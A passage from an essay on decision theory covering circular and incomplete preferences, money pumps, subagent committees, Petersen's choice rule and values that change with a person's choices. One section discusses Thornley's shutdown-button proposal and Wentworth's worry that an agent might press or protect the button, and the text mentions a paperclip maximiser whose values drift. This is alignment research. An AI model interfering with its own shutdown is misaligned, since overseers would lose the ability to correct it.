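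On this interpretation, the agent has two complete ways of valuing bundles instead of just a list of acceptable swaps. This seems to fit Grace's example, because she draws the agent's preferences as two overlapping sets of lines, with each line connecting bundles the agent considers equally good. The agent then has a reason to stop losing money on apples, but not yet a reason to prefer one price to the other.

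### When circles spread everywhere

Grace wasn't sure that every incoherent agent is implicitly indifferent between everything. She thought it should be possible for incoherence to affect only a limited range of options, but hadn't worked out when. *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) gives a precise answer for one large class of cases in voting theory. In its model, a policy is a point in a space with two or more dimensions, such as the tax rate and the defence budget. Each voter has an ideal point and prefers policies closer to it.

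Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) explain in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* that, under the theorem, either there is a policy that no other policy beats in a majority vote, or any two policies belong to a cycle of majority preferences. If there are cycles, they can't stay within a small region of the space.

The "voters" could also be considerations within a single agent, like taste, price and health in the pizza example. Suppose a woman choosing a house wants to live near her workplace, her parents and the beach. Her parents live 10 km east of her workplace, and the beach is 10 km north of it. She prefers one house to another if it is closer to at least two of the three places.

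| House, measured from her workplace | To work | To her parents | To the beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 km east, 3 km north | 4.2 km | 7.6 km | 7.6 km |
| 3 km east, 2 km south | 3.6 km | 7.3 km | 12.4 km |
| 11 km east, 6 km north | 12.5 km | 6.1 km | 11.7 km |
| 10 km west, 6 km north | 11.7 km | 20.9 km | 10.8 km |

She prefers each house to the one above it. But the last house is farther than the first from all three places, so she also prefers the first house to the last. According to the theorem, she could get from any house on the map to any other through a series of moves like these, approving each one.

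Her preferences don't go in circles if the considerations balance perfectly. Suppose she cares about five places, four at the corners of a square and one at its centre. Of any two houses, she then prefers the one nearer the centre, so her preferences are consistent and a house at the centre is her favourite. But if one of the corner places moves even slightly to the side, the symmetry fails. *On the Size and Location of the Yolk in Spatial Voting Games* describes the result as a global cycle that engulfs the entire space.

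McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved a similar result for voters whose preferences need not depend only on distance. They can have any continuous utility functions, provided that no two voters have the same preferences in any small region. Virtually all points then belong to the same set of circles, including points that every voter likes less than some alternative.

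This supports Grace's suspicion that a small inconsistency can affect all of an agent's preferences, but not the conclusion that everything is equally good. Grace's argument in effect replaces the agent's preferences with their *transitive closure*, which treats every chain of preferences as a direct preference. McKelvey considers doing the same with majority preferences and concludes that the closure is useless as a rule for social choice because it ranks almost all the options as equal. Nobody would infer that a town is indifferent between two policies when all its residents consider one worse.

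### How long the chain has to be

The theorem guarantees that a chain exists, but not that it is short. Feld and colleagues measure how far the voters are from perfect balance using the *yolk*, which is the smallest circle that touches every line with no more than half of the voters' ideal points on either side. If all these lines meet at one point, the yolk has radius zero and there are no preference cycles.

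If the yolk has radius r, a single majority vote can move the outcome at most 2r farther from the yolk's centre, so k votes can move it at most 2kr farther. In the house example, the yolk is the circle that just fits inside the triangle formed by the three places, and its radius is about 2.9 km. Each move can take the woman at most 5.9 km farther out, so she would need at least 18 moves to get from the first house to one 100 km from the centre. If the yolk's radius were only 100 metres, she would need about 500.

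Moving towards the centre is much easier. Feld and colleagues prove that two votes are always enough to reach any point closer to the centre than the present one. Rules against large changes make moving outwards harder still. In one of their examples, the yolk has radius 1 and no step can be longer than 6. A single vote can move the outcome outwards by as much as 2 if it starts at a distance of 2 from the centre, but by only about 0.2 if it starts at a distance of 30.

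The apple agent's losses similarly depend on the size of its inconsistency. If its two prices were $1 and $1.01, a trader would need a hundred purchases and a hundred sales to take one dollar from it. The agent might well get bored first, or refuse a trade because of the effort. This could be why slightly incoherent people don't act as if they were indifferent between everything, although the number of steps doesn't affect an argument that allows chains of any length.

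### One-way trades

One reader suggested to Grace that an agent could have incoherent preferences about ordinary goods but coherent preferences about its "sacred" values, the ones it refuses to exchange for ordinary goods. This could hold as long as the agent didn't trade between the two, or traded in only one direction.

Suppose the apple agent would pay any amount for medicine it needs and wouldn't go without it for any amount of money. It may still trade apples and dollars in a circle. But no series of trades it finds acceptable leads from good health to bad health, so the circular trades can't make it indifferent between the two.

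This agent also has a reason to care about its losses that doesn't depend on its preferences about apples. If it loses enough money, it can't afford medicine. Its preferences about health are consistent, so it can use them to judge that it would be better off with a single price for apples.

The protection fails if there is any price at which the agent would give up its health. In another discussion of sacred values, a commenter argued that there is always such a price, and that people refuse all trades only because they don't expect anyone to offer it. The protection also fails if the agent would accept a small risk to its health for money. An agent that refused every such risk, even crossing a street for a $10 bill, would keep the circle contained, but only by violating Continuity as well.

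One-way trades can also protect the agent's money. Suppose it still considers both prices reasonable, but only buys apples at $1 or less and only sells them at $2 or more. After p purchases at $1 and q sales at $2, its holdings have changed by p − q apples and 2q − p dollars. That is a gain of q dollars if apples are worth $1 and p dollars if they are worth $2, so it can't lose at either price. The agent still hasn't decided what an apple is worth, and if someone offers to buy or sell one for $1.50, it doesn't trade. But it is no longer willing to buy at $2 or sell at $1, so it has lost some of the preferences that Grace gave it.

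### Reasons to reform and predictions of reform

Grace distinguishes three ways in which arguments for coherence could affect what agents are like. An agent may have an incentive to reform its own preferences, its creator may have an incentive to make it coherent, or coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. Only the agent's own incentive bears on whether it should consider reform an improvement. Several readers' answers to her puzzle mix these together.

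One commenter described a prizewinner who can choose between five lovely plates, the same five with ten ugly ones added, and five middling plates. She might prefer the larger set to the five lovely plates because it has more plates, but prefer the middling plates to the larger set because their average quality is higher, and the lovely plates to the middling ones for the same reason. The commenter knew of no experiment that had tested exactly this, but found the circle plausible because people can't keep every aspect of a situation in mind at once, and different comparisons draw attention to different aspects.

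If she paid 25 cents for each exchange, after three she would have her lovely plates back and be 75 cents poorer. The commenter expected her to notice, because she would compare her position with the one three trades ago as well as comparing each new set with the last. She would then have her own reason to stop, since having the same plates and less money is worse whether she wants more plates or better ones.

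We can imagine an agent that never makes this comparison. In another discussion, a commenter suggested that an agent with circular preferences has only local preferences, which cover only whether to make the trade in front of it. The commenter compared this to measuring utility by how far a wheel has turned. After two full turns, the wheel is back where it started, but the measured angle has increased by 4π. We can always tell whether the next small turn increases the angle, but we can't work out the total from the wheel's position. Such an agent has no reason to stop trading when someone points out that it has less money than it had three trades ago. Grace's agent is different because it prefers $2 to $1 regardless of how it got either amount.

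The commenter with the plates also proposed that people have a standing preference against working at cross-purposes with themselves. When two of someone's preferences undermine each other, she can often satisfy both better by preventing the conflict, so she is likely to develop a habit of looking for such conflicts. The commenter compared this habit to the way traders make a market's prices more consistent by looking for differences they can profit from.

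An agent with this standing preference has a reason to become more coherent even before it has lost anything. But the fact that other agents tend to develop the preference gives no such reason to an agent without it. We could try to persuade that agent to adopt the preference by pointing out how much it loses because its preferences conflict, but this would rely on the agent's dislike of waste, as the comparison with three trades ago already does.

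Perhaps inconsistency is itself a reason to reform, whatever the agent prefers. Philosophers disagree about the corresponding question for beliefs. According to Philosophie.ch (2020), John Broome is convinced that we ought to have consistent beliefs but can't find a satisfactory argument for it, while Niko Kolodny argues that there is no reason to be consistent. Schmidt (2023), in *Facts about incoherence as non-evidential epistemic reasons*, takes the opposite view to Kolodny's, arguing that incoherence in someone's attitudes to a claim can be a reason to suspend judgement about it. Even if something similar holds for preferences, it would be hard to use here, because the apple agent still has to accept or refuse the next offer.

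A different reader argued from natural selection that creatures that endlessly go back and forth tend to die out, because they waste energy or because other creatures evolve to exploit them. *Agency and Coherence* adds that this pressure grows once coherent agents are around. In a world without other agents, an incoherent agent falls into traps only by chance, but coherent agents will look for ways to exploit it. This may explain why the creatures we meet are fairly coherent. But it is a prediction about which agents will survive, so it gives a particular agent a reason to change only if that agent wants to survive.

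Even as a prediction, the argument that losses push agents toward coherence has limits. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Grace, lists what an agent would need to reform without outside intervention. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency and change its own preferences, and the likely losses must be large enough to justify the effort. It must also treat the losses as a reason to become coherent, rather than infer that losing money is good because it is equivalent to a series of good exchanges. Grace points out that humans are still incoherent in Allais's choices between lotteries, so the pressure can't be overwhelming.

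An agent may become less coherent even when it reasons well. Babic shows this for degrees of belief. If an agent's probabilities are already incoherent, standard Bayesian updating can make them more or less coherent, depending on what the agent observes. Grace's impression is that people generally become more coherent over time, but good reasoning doesn't guarantee this at each step.

### Where a reformed agent ends up

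Grace's conjecture that a reformed agent will be much like it was before, only less conflicted, is also a prediction. She can therefore expect agents to reform in a particular direction while doubting that they have a reason to reform. She offers it as an initially plausible guess about a wide range of ways to reform, and doesn't argue that an agent's old preferences deserve special respect.

The apple agent has some reason of its own to settle on a price between $1 and $2, because any price in that range preserves every judgement on which its two old prices agree. If one bundle is better than another at both $1 and $2, it is also better at any price in between. If the agent settled on $5, it would buy an apple for $4, which is a bad deal at both of its old prices.

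But this doesn't tell the agent where in the range to settle. The midpoint of $1 and $2 is $1.50. If the agent instead counts apples per dollar, its two values are 1 and 0.5, and their midpoint of 0.75 makes an apple worth about $1.33. Grace's example of a red ball worth between ten and fifteen blue ones has the same ambiguity, since the midpoint is 12.5 if we count blue balls per red ball, but 12, the figure she gives, if we count red balls per blue ball. To pick the nearest consistent preferences, an agent first needs a way to measure distance between preferences, and its two prices don't determine one.

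## An agent that keeps whichever pizza it already has

The apple agent that buys only at $1 or less and sells only at $2 or more won't buy or sell at $1.50. In 2019 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, described an agent that behaves this way with pizza. It won't swap anchovy for mushroom or mushroom for anchovy. Because it refuses both trades, nobody can get it to trade in a circle, and Wentworth saw nothing wrong with its preferences.

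These preferences are incomplete. They are also path-dependent, since the pizza the agent ends up with depends on the one it started with. Unlike an agent with circular preferences, this agent has no conflict to resolve. If it considers adopting a utility function, it has to ask whether it has any reason to rank the pizzas it has left unranked and, if so, which to rank higher.

### How a gap differs from indifference

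An indifferent agent wouldn't prefer either pizza, so we need a way to tell indifference from a gap in the agent's preferences. Suppose the anchovy pizza comes with a free drink, which the agent wants. If the agent considers plain anchovy exactly as good as mushroom, it must prefer anchovy with a drink to mushroom. If it still has no preference, it has a gap and wasn't indifferent. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument.

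Thornley illustrates the contrast with two choices. An agent that is indifferent between two pots of ten one-dollar bills will take whichever pot gets an eleventh. But someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may still have none when the egg comes with an extra dollar. Even if she has to choose and picks the album on a whim, that doesn't mean she considers it better than the egg or exactly as good.

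Completeness rules out such gaps, and the axiom has had critics from the start. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) quotes von Neumann and Morgenstern's remark that it is "very dubious" whether the assumption is appropriate or even convenient. Robert Aumann developed a version of their theory without it in 1962. He gave the example of someone who prefers cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, and prefers the lottery to cocoa if the odds are reversed, but won't name the odds at which the two are equally good. Aumann doubted that rationality requires her to name them.

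Chang (1997), in *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, argues that two options can be "on a par" rather than incomparable, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. This matters to her because she holds that we can't justify a choice between options we can't compare. If anchovy and mushroom are on a par, the agent may be able to justify choosing either, but it still has no ranking of the two.

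### A committee whose members have vetoes

Wentworth modelled the agent as a committee. Each member has an ordinary utility function, and the committee makes a trade only if no member objects. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and Lorell put themselves on the committee and assign these utilities.

| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
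| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

Both members prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so the committee does too. John ranks anchovy below the other two and David ranks it above them, so John vetoes any swap to anchovy and David vetoes any swap away from it.

No utility function represents the committee's preferences. It would have to give two toppings the same number whenever the committee has no preference between them, so mushroom would get the same number as anchovy, and anchovy the same as pepperoni. Mushroom and pepperoni would then have the same number, even though the committee prefers pepperoni.

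Wentworth observed that a committee can represent any preferences over finitely many options as long as the preferences contain no circles. The members don't have to be people, or even separate parts of a mind. We can plot each option as a point, with one axis for each member's utility, so that the agent prefers one option to another exactly when the first is higher on every axis. The pizza example needs two axes, and more complicated preferences may need more.

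Wentworth got the idea from financial markets. Suppose a market has two traders, and Alice cares more about peppers while Bob cares more about mushrooms. Someone offers the market 25,000 peppers in exchange for 10,000 mushrooms. Alice may accept if she owns most of the goods, while Bob may refuse if he owns most of them, even if the market price was the same in both cases. Whether the market accepts depends on which trader became rich, so an outsider who sees only prices will find its preferences path-dependent.

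### Losing the pepperoni

Suppose the agent treats a gap as permission to choose either option. It starts with pepperoni, and a trader offers anchovy. The agent has no preference between them, so it might accept. The trader then offers mushroom for the anchovy, and the agent might accept again. It now has mushroom, although it prefers pepperoni and could have kept it.

This is the money pump for Completeness, which Ruth Chang suggested and Gustafsson discusses in his book. It is weaker than the pump against circular preferences because the agent's preferences allow the trades but never require them. An agent that keeps what it has whenever it faces a preferential gap would refuse the first offer and still have its pepperoni pizza.

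But keeping what it has can also leave the agent worse off. Suppose it starts with mushroom, and the trader offers to swap mushroom for anchovy, then anchovy for pepperoni. John vetoes the first trade, so the committee never has the anchovy it needs for the second. Even if John allowed the first trade, David would veto the second. The agent is stuck with mushroom, although both members would rather have pepperoni.

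Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, persuaded Wentworth that this is a defect. Members who foresee such losses have a reason to agree in advance on which vetoes to give up.

### A contract between David and John

Suppose the committee has a 1/3 chance of having mushroom and being offered anchovy, and a 2/3 chance of having anchovy and being offered pepperoni. Without a contract, it refuses either offer, so David's expected utility is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 3 = 2.33, and John's is 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1 = 1.33.

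Now suppose they sign a contract before they know which offer will come. John gives up his veto on the swap from mushroom to anchovy. In return, David gives up his veto on the swap from anchovy to pepperoni with probability q, decided by a random draw. David's expected utility is ⅓ × 3 + ⅔ × (2q + 3(1 − q)) = 3 − 2q/3. John's is ⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × (3q + 1(1 − q)) = 1 + 4q/3.

| Contract | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David expects | John expects |
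|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2.33 | 1.33 |
| q = 1/4 | 0 | 5/6 | 1/6 | 2.83 | 1.33 |
| q = 1/2 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2.67 | 1.67 |
| q = 3/4 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| q = 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2.33 | 2.33 |

David gains if q is below 1 and John gains if q is above 1/4, so both prefer any contract with q between 1/4 and 1 to no contract.

Once David and John have signed the contract and made the random draw, a utility function can represent the committee's preferences. If David gives up his veto, the committee ranks pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom third. If he keeps it, the committee ranks both anchovy and pepperoni above mushroom but won't swap either of those two for the other, so over these three pizzas it acts like an agent that considers anchovy and pepperoni equally good. Each value of q sets the odds of a lottery between these two ways of completing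 the committee's preferences.

Wentworth and Lorell generalise this to any agent that prefers one option to another and has no view on how a third compares with either. Such an agent can always add preferences at random in a way that shifts some probability from the worse option to the better one without changing its chance of getting the third. In the pizza example, John's concession makes anchovy more likely by 1/3 and David's makes it less likely by 2q/3, so the two cancel out when q = 1/2. The agent then has the same chance of anchovy as before, but a 1/3 chance of pepperoni instead of a 1/3 chance of mushroom.

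This contract has an advantage over the others because David and John both gain from it however strongly they feel, provided they rank the toppings as they do now. At q = 0.3, by contrast, John would lose if he disliked anchovy somewhat more.

The recipe finds a contract that both members prefer to the status quo, but not necessarily the best one. David would rather have q = 0.4 and John would rather have q = 0.6, so the committee has no preference among those two contracts and the recipe's. The recipe's answer also depends on the offers the agent expects. If the two offers were equally likely and the members' tastes were unchanged, the chance of anchovy would stay the same only at q = 1.

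Wentworth and Lorell leave the choice among acceptable contracts as a bargaining problem. With the numbers above, splitting the gains equally would give q = 1/2. If we double all of John's utilities, which changes none of his preferences, the equal split moves to q = 2/5. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two gains, so it gives q = 5/8 regardless of the units. The agent could adopt Nash's rule, but this would add a standard of fairness that isn't part of its preferences about pizza.

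The argument also depends on David and John agreeing on the odds. If David thought there was only a 1/10 chance of starting with mushroom, he would accept only values of q below 2/9. John, who still thinks the chance is 1/3, would insist on more than 1/4, so no value of q would suit them both. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might make a deal possible. This problem is less serious for a single agent with one set of beliefs, since the "members" are only a way of describing its preferences.

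They also admit that their members are oddly short-sighted. Each member considers only the pizza in front of him when an offer comes, but thinks ahead when signing the contract. This could describe an agent whose designer sets its preferences in advance. A member who always thought ahead would value a pizza partly for what he could later trade it for. He might want mushroom, for example, because vegetarians keep offering sausage for it.

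### Better chances without a better pizza

The contract with q = 1/2 never gives the agent a pizza that it prefers to the one it would have had without the contract. If it would have had mushroom, it gets anchovy, and it has no preference between those. If it would have had anchovy, it gets either anchovy or pepperoni, and it has no preference between those either. The agent gains only if we judge the contract by the chances of getting each pizza, before the outcome is known.

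*Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) discusses whether an agent should follow a principle called Stochastic Dominance. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide which of two boxes gets an anchovy pizza and which gets a mushroom one, then adds a drink to the box on the right. Both boxes give the agent an even chance of either pizza, but only the right one includes a drink. Stochastic Dominance requires the agent to prefer the right box, because it offers the same chances of better outcomes.

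The rival principle, Statewise Maximality, permits the agent to take the left box. The left box contains either anchovy or mushroom, and the right box contains the other pizza and a drink. The agent doesn't prefer the right box's contents in either case, so if it takes the left box, it is certain not to end up with something worse than what was in the right one.

An agent that accepts Statewise Maximality may refuse the contract for the same reason, since refusing never leaves it with a pizza it likes less. Francis and Gustafsson favor Stochastic Dominance and reject two standard arguments for Statewise Maximality, one based on what a fully informed agent would prefer and the other on the importance of final outcomes. If they are right, the agent must consider the contract an improvement. This seems plausible in the case of the boxes, because it is hard to see why anyone who wants the drink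 should leave it behind.

*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) challenges a different step, valuing a lottery by each member's expected utility. Suppose a ham pizza is worth 10 to David and 0 to John, an olive pizza is worth 0 to David and 10 to John, and a plain one is worth 4 to each. An even chance of ham or olives is worth 5 to each of them, so the committee prefers this lottery to the plain pizza. The agent would therefore give up a plain pizza for the lottery, even though it prefers neither ham nor olives to plain.

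The paper's Negative Dominance axiom forbids this. If an agent prefers one lottery to another, it must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. The paper proves that this axiom conflicts with Independence when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options, and recommends exploring theories that give up Independence.

The pizza contract satisfies Negative Dominance, because it can yield pepperoni, and the agent could get mushroom without it. But the argument for q = 1/2 replaces a 1/3 chance of mushroom with a 1/3 chance of pepperoni, and it uses Independence to ignore the 2/3 chance of anchovy that both options share. Anyone who rejects Independence needs another reason to count the replacement as a gain, and Stochastic Dominance could provide one.

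### Remembering what one has turned down

Thornley thinks an agent can avoid losses without filling the gaps in its preferences. Under his rule, the agent never chooses an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. In the money pump, it may give up pepperoni for anchovy, but it must then refuse mushroom, because it likes mushroom less than the pepperoni it turned down. It still has no preference between anchovy and mushroom, so refusing doesn't go against any preference.

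Thornley's proof that the rule never forces the agent to act against its preferences assumes that the agent can foresee its options and work backwards from them, and that its strict preferences are transitive. To see why these assumptions matter, suppose the agent turned down A and can now choose only between B and C. The rule forbids B because it is worse than A, but the agent prefers B to C. By transitivity, C is also worse than A, so turning down A guaranteed that the agent would get something worse. An agent that foresaw these offers would not have turned down A.

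In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) turns this idea into a general theory. He starts from a choice rule that Bradley (2015) calls Strong Maximality in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. The agent first eliminates every option it likes less than another available one. If it is indifferent between an eliminated option and a remaining one, it eliminates the remaining one too.

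For example, an agent might prefer pepperoni to mushroom and be indifferent between mushroom and ham, but have no view on how ham compares with pepperoni. The agent eliminates mushroom because pepperoni is better, and then ham because ham is only as good as mushroom. Bradley requires only that no chain of options, each at least as good as the next, leads back to its start if it includes a strict preference, so preferences need not be transitive. This condition holds exactly when the preferences have at least one completion.

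Petersen's version of the rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies to whole plans and requires the agent to remember earlier stages. The agent finds the plans that are acceptable now, rules out any that another of them beat at an earlier stage, and chooses freely among the rest.

He proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain, as judged by its own incomplete preferences. Under certainty, this holds for an agent that looks for the best plan again at each step and for one that works backwards from its last choice. A resolute agent, which sticks to the plan it chose at the start, avoids these losses almost by definition.

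The proofs also cover uncertainty, but for the agent that plans afresh at each step, they require that the probability of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. This condition would fail if, for example, the trader offered pepperoni only when he predicted that the agent would accept. The agent that works backwards doesn't need the condition. Petersen assumes throughout that the agent's preferences satisfy Bradley's requirement and stay the same over time, and that the agent has precise probabilities rather than a range of them. He also assumes at first that the agent knows which choices it might face, but later relaxes this.

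### Whether the rule recovers the forgone gains

The example with the two possible offers shows the difference that judging whole plans makes. Before the agent knows which offer it will get, it has four simple plans.

| Has mushroom, offered anchovy | Has anchovy, offered pepperoni | David expects | John expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Refuse | 2.33 | 1.33 |
| Accept | Refuse | 3.00 | 1.00 |
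| Refuse | Accept | 1.67 | 2.67 |
| Accept | Accept | 2.33 | 2.33 |

Always refusing is worse than always accepting, since David expects the same from both and John expects more from accepting. If the committee insisted that David gain as well, it could accept the anchovy and toss a coin to decide whether to accept the pepperoni, which is the contract with q = 1/2. The agent therefore doesn't need to change its preferences to reject the plan of always keeping what it has.

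Thornley's short rule doesn't reach this result, because whether the agent keeps mushroom or anchovy, it hasn't turned down anything better than the pizza it keeps. Neither refusal is a mistake on its own. The loss comes from combining them, so the agent has to compare complete plans to find it. Petersen's rule has the agent do this, and in this example it answers the argument from forgone gains.

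Wentworth and Lorell have a good argument against always keeping what one has, but it doesn't show that every agent with gaps in its preferences should fill them. Their committee forgoes gains because it treats each gap as a veto. Thornley and Petersen instead let the agent cross a gap in either direction, as long as its overall plan isn't worse than another one.

### Whether the agent completes its preferences anyway

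Ignoring ties, the three remaining plans in the table correspond to the three ways of adding anchovy to a ranking with pepperoni above mushroom. An agent with David's ranking would accept anchovy and refuse pepperoni, one with John's ranking would do the reverse, and one that ranked anchovy between the other two would accept both. The rejected plan fits no completion because it treats mushroom as at least as good as anchovy and anchovy as at least as good as pepperoni.

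Wentworth raised this problem in general terms in the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. As he understood the rule, the agent chooses a plan at the start and from then on behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan, though we may not be able to predict which ones. In his view, the rule makes the agent complete its preferences at the very beginning rather than preventing it from doing so.

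Petersen replies that picking an option doesn't mean preferring it. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that has no view on how a bale of hay compares with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will get there, but the mule still doesn't prefer hay. If it faced the same choice tomorrow, it might go to the water.

The pizza agent could likewise choose anchovy today and pepperoni tomorrow from a menu of all three toppings, but it would never choose mushroom. Indifference between anchovy and pepperoni would also explain these choices, but an indifferent agent would always take whichever of the two came with a free drink, while the agent with a gap might not. This difference may never show in a single sequence of trades.

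The two sides mostly disagree about which of these facts matters for AI safety. Thornley has proposed designing artificial agents with no preference between being shut down earlier and later, so that they have no reason to interfere with a shutdown button. Wentworth worries that such an agent might still choose and carry out a plan that involves pressing or protecting the button, so he cares about what the agent does, not which other plans it would also have found acceptable. Petersen answers that the gaps are only one part of Thornley's proposal, which includes further conditions meant to rule out such plans.

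Another commenter pressed Wentworth's point with a case in which the agent can see every offer in advance. In pizza terms, the agent has mushroom and knows it can trade that for anchovy, and then the anchovy for pepperoni. It has no preference between mushroom and anchovy, but despite this gap it must accept the anchovy, because it prefers pepperoni to mushroom. Petersen agrees that the agent must make the first trade, but points out that it may still end up with either anchovy or pepperoni.

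Sometimes the rule does make the agent act as if a gap had closed. Suppose it gives up pepperoni for anchovy, thinking the trading is over, and then gets a surprise offer of mushroom. An extended version of Petersen's rule makes it refuse, because it knows it could have had pepperoni. If it had started with anchovy and never seen pepperoni, it could have accepted. The agent now treats anchovy as better than mushroom only because of its history.

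Petersen proves that this effect has a limit. Suppose the options fall into classes, and the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. The agent then always remains free to choose between the classes' best options. Here, mushroom and pepperoni form one class and anchovy another, so no sequence of surprises can force the agent to choose pepperoni over anchovy, or the reverse. Petersen admits that he hasn't covered cases with both surprises and chance events, and that his reply about known choices is a conceptual argument rather than a theorem.

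Later work has mostly built on these results without settling the disagreement with Wentworth. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) cite Thornley and Petersen in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* to argue that a rational agent doesn't have to maximise expected utility. Petersen lists *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom* as forthcoming in the journal *Theory and Decision*. A May 2026 post, whose title denies that decision theory proves useful AI systems will doom us, still links to his original essay.

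A more practical objection is that complete preferences are simpler. One commenter argued that anyone who can build a capable agent that has gaps in its preferences and follows Petersen's rule can just as easily build one with complete preferences, which doesn't need the rule. This may well be true for a designer, who can choose a completion by her own standards. But the pizza agent has only its own preferences, and these allow it to adopt David's ranking, John's ranking or the one in between, or to leave its gaps open and plan carefully.

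## A career that changes the values of the person who takes it

The pizza agent's history mattered because its preferences had gaps. But a person can have a complete ranking of her options and still lack a fixed standard if her choice will change that ranking. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) describes Aneri, who has been offered jobs as a conservation officer for her local council and as a trainee police officer. She currently values conformity a little more than self-direction. Conservation work suits her because it mostly involves following protocols but leaves her some freedom. Police work leaves very little, and she would find it frustrating with her current values.

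However, Aneri knows that people's values tend to change to fit their jobs. If she joins the police, she will probably come to value conformity much more, and police work will then suit her slightly better than conservation work suits her now. Pettigrew cites research by the psychologist Anat Bardi and colleagues suggesting that police training itself changes recruits' values.

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit called choices like this "big decisions", and L. A. Paul calls the experiences they lead to "personally transformative". Pettigrew's other examples, in a 2021 Open for Debate blog post that followed his book and is also called *Choosing for Changing Selves*, are becoming a parent and emigrating. Aneri may also be unable to tell what being a police officer is like until she becomes one, a kind of difficulty that Paul raises. *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience* (Randell,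 2023) illustrates it with durian. Nobody knows what the fruit tastes like, or whether they like it, until they try it. Let's suppose at first that Aneri can predict both the work and her later values, so that her only problem is which values to judge by.

### Approval before and after the move

Aneri could count a move between the jobs as an improvement only if she prefers the new job by both her values before the move and her values after it. To apply this test, she only has to know how she would rank the jobs at each time. She doesn't have to compare the strength of her present and later preferences, which would require a common scale.

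Her conservation values are the ones she has now and would keep as a conservation officer. Her police values are the ones she would acquire if she joined the police. Either set could favour either job, so there are four combinations.

| Conservation values favour | Police values favour | Moves she prefers beforehand | Moves she prefers afterwards | Moves that pass the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
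| Police | Police | To police | To police | To police |
| Conservation | Conservation | To conservation | To conservation | To conservation |
| Police | Conservation | Both | Neither | Neither |
| Conservation | Police | Neither | Both | Neither |

If both sets of values favour the same job, she has a reason to take it whichever set she starts with. If the values she holds in each job favour the other, and she judges each move only by the values she has before it, she would approve of moving in both directions and could go back and forth forever.

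Another of Pettigrew's characters, Cheragh, is in this position. She has been planning a novel for five years, and it would meet her present literary standards. Writing it would raise her standards so much that she would regret having written it, but she will also regret it if she doesn't write the novel.

Aneri has the opposite problem, since each set of her values favours the job that goes with it. She wouldn't want to leave either job, but she would be glad of either move once she had made it. Both moves therefore count as improvements if we use only the values she has after a move, and neither does if we use only the values she has before it or require her approval both before and after.

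Police work fails the test when Aneri considers it now, but that doesn't show she should choose conservation work. If she were already a police officer, conservation work would fail the test too. The test gives a clear answer only when the two sets of values agree, so it can't settle her choice while her current values conflict with those she would have as a police officer.

### Tastes that lean towards what one has

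In his 2001 lecture *Welfare Economics bei endogenen Präferenzen*, the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker compared this kind of problem to using a measuring rod that changes with the object it measures. He wanted to know whether economists can still say people are becoming better off when consumption changes what people want.

His answer depends on whether preferences are *adaptive*, which roughly means that they lean towards what one already has. More exactly, someone who prefers a new option to her present one before switching still prefers it after switching. This excludes Cheragh's kind of restlessness. An *improvement sequence* is a chain of moves, each of which the person prefers at the time she makes it. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2013) states that no improvement sequence runs in a circle if preferences are adaptive and also satisfy continuity,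 non-satiation (wanting more of the goods in question) and a technical condition called regularity. He also proves the converse, that if no improvement sequence runs in a circle, preferences must be adaptive.

Favouring the current job can prevent a worker from cycling between jobs. Suppose three jobs have basic scores of 5, 6 and 8, and a worker adds 2 to the score of whichever job she has. If she starts in the first job, she values it at 7, so she will move to the third but not the second. If she starts in the second, she values it at 8, the same as the third, and stays. Where she ends up depends on where she starts, but she only ever moves to a job with a higher basic score, so she can never return to one she has left.

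In von Weizsäcker's theory, a "quasi-utility function" serves as the basic score. If it assigns a higher number to one bundle of goods than to another, an improvement sequence leads from the lower-scoring bundle to the higher-scoring one. People's changing tastes can therefore produce a stable ranking, even though no single set of tastes produces it.

Without the further conditions, a series of moves that each pass the before-and-after test can still lead back to the starting point. Suppose a worker's ranking of three jobs depends on which one she has.

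| Job she has | Her ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Conservation | Police, conservation, teaching |
| Police | Teaching, police, conservation |
| Teaching | Conservation, teaching, police |

She moves from conservation to the police, then to teaching, then back to conservation. Before each move she prefers the new job to the one she has, and afterward she still prefers it to the one she left. Each of her rankings is also consistent. Von Weizsäcker's theorem doesn't apply to her because it concerns goods that come in continuously varying amounts, and she is choosing among three separate jobs.

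Even where the theorem applies, it may not give Aneri the comparison she wants. Suppose a long series of jobs lay between conservation and police work, each with slightly less freedom but slightly better pay than the last. She might approve of every step and end up in the police, although police work conflicts with her present values. The paperclip maximiser that approved two changes to its utility function and ended up with no paperclips had the same problem. A high quasi-utility would mean that Aneri could reach a job by steps she approved of along the way, but not that she has a reason to want it now.

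### Sour grapes

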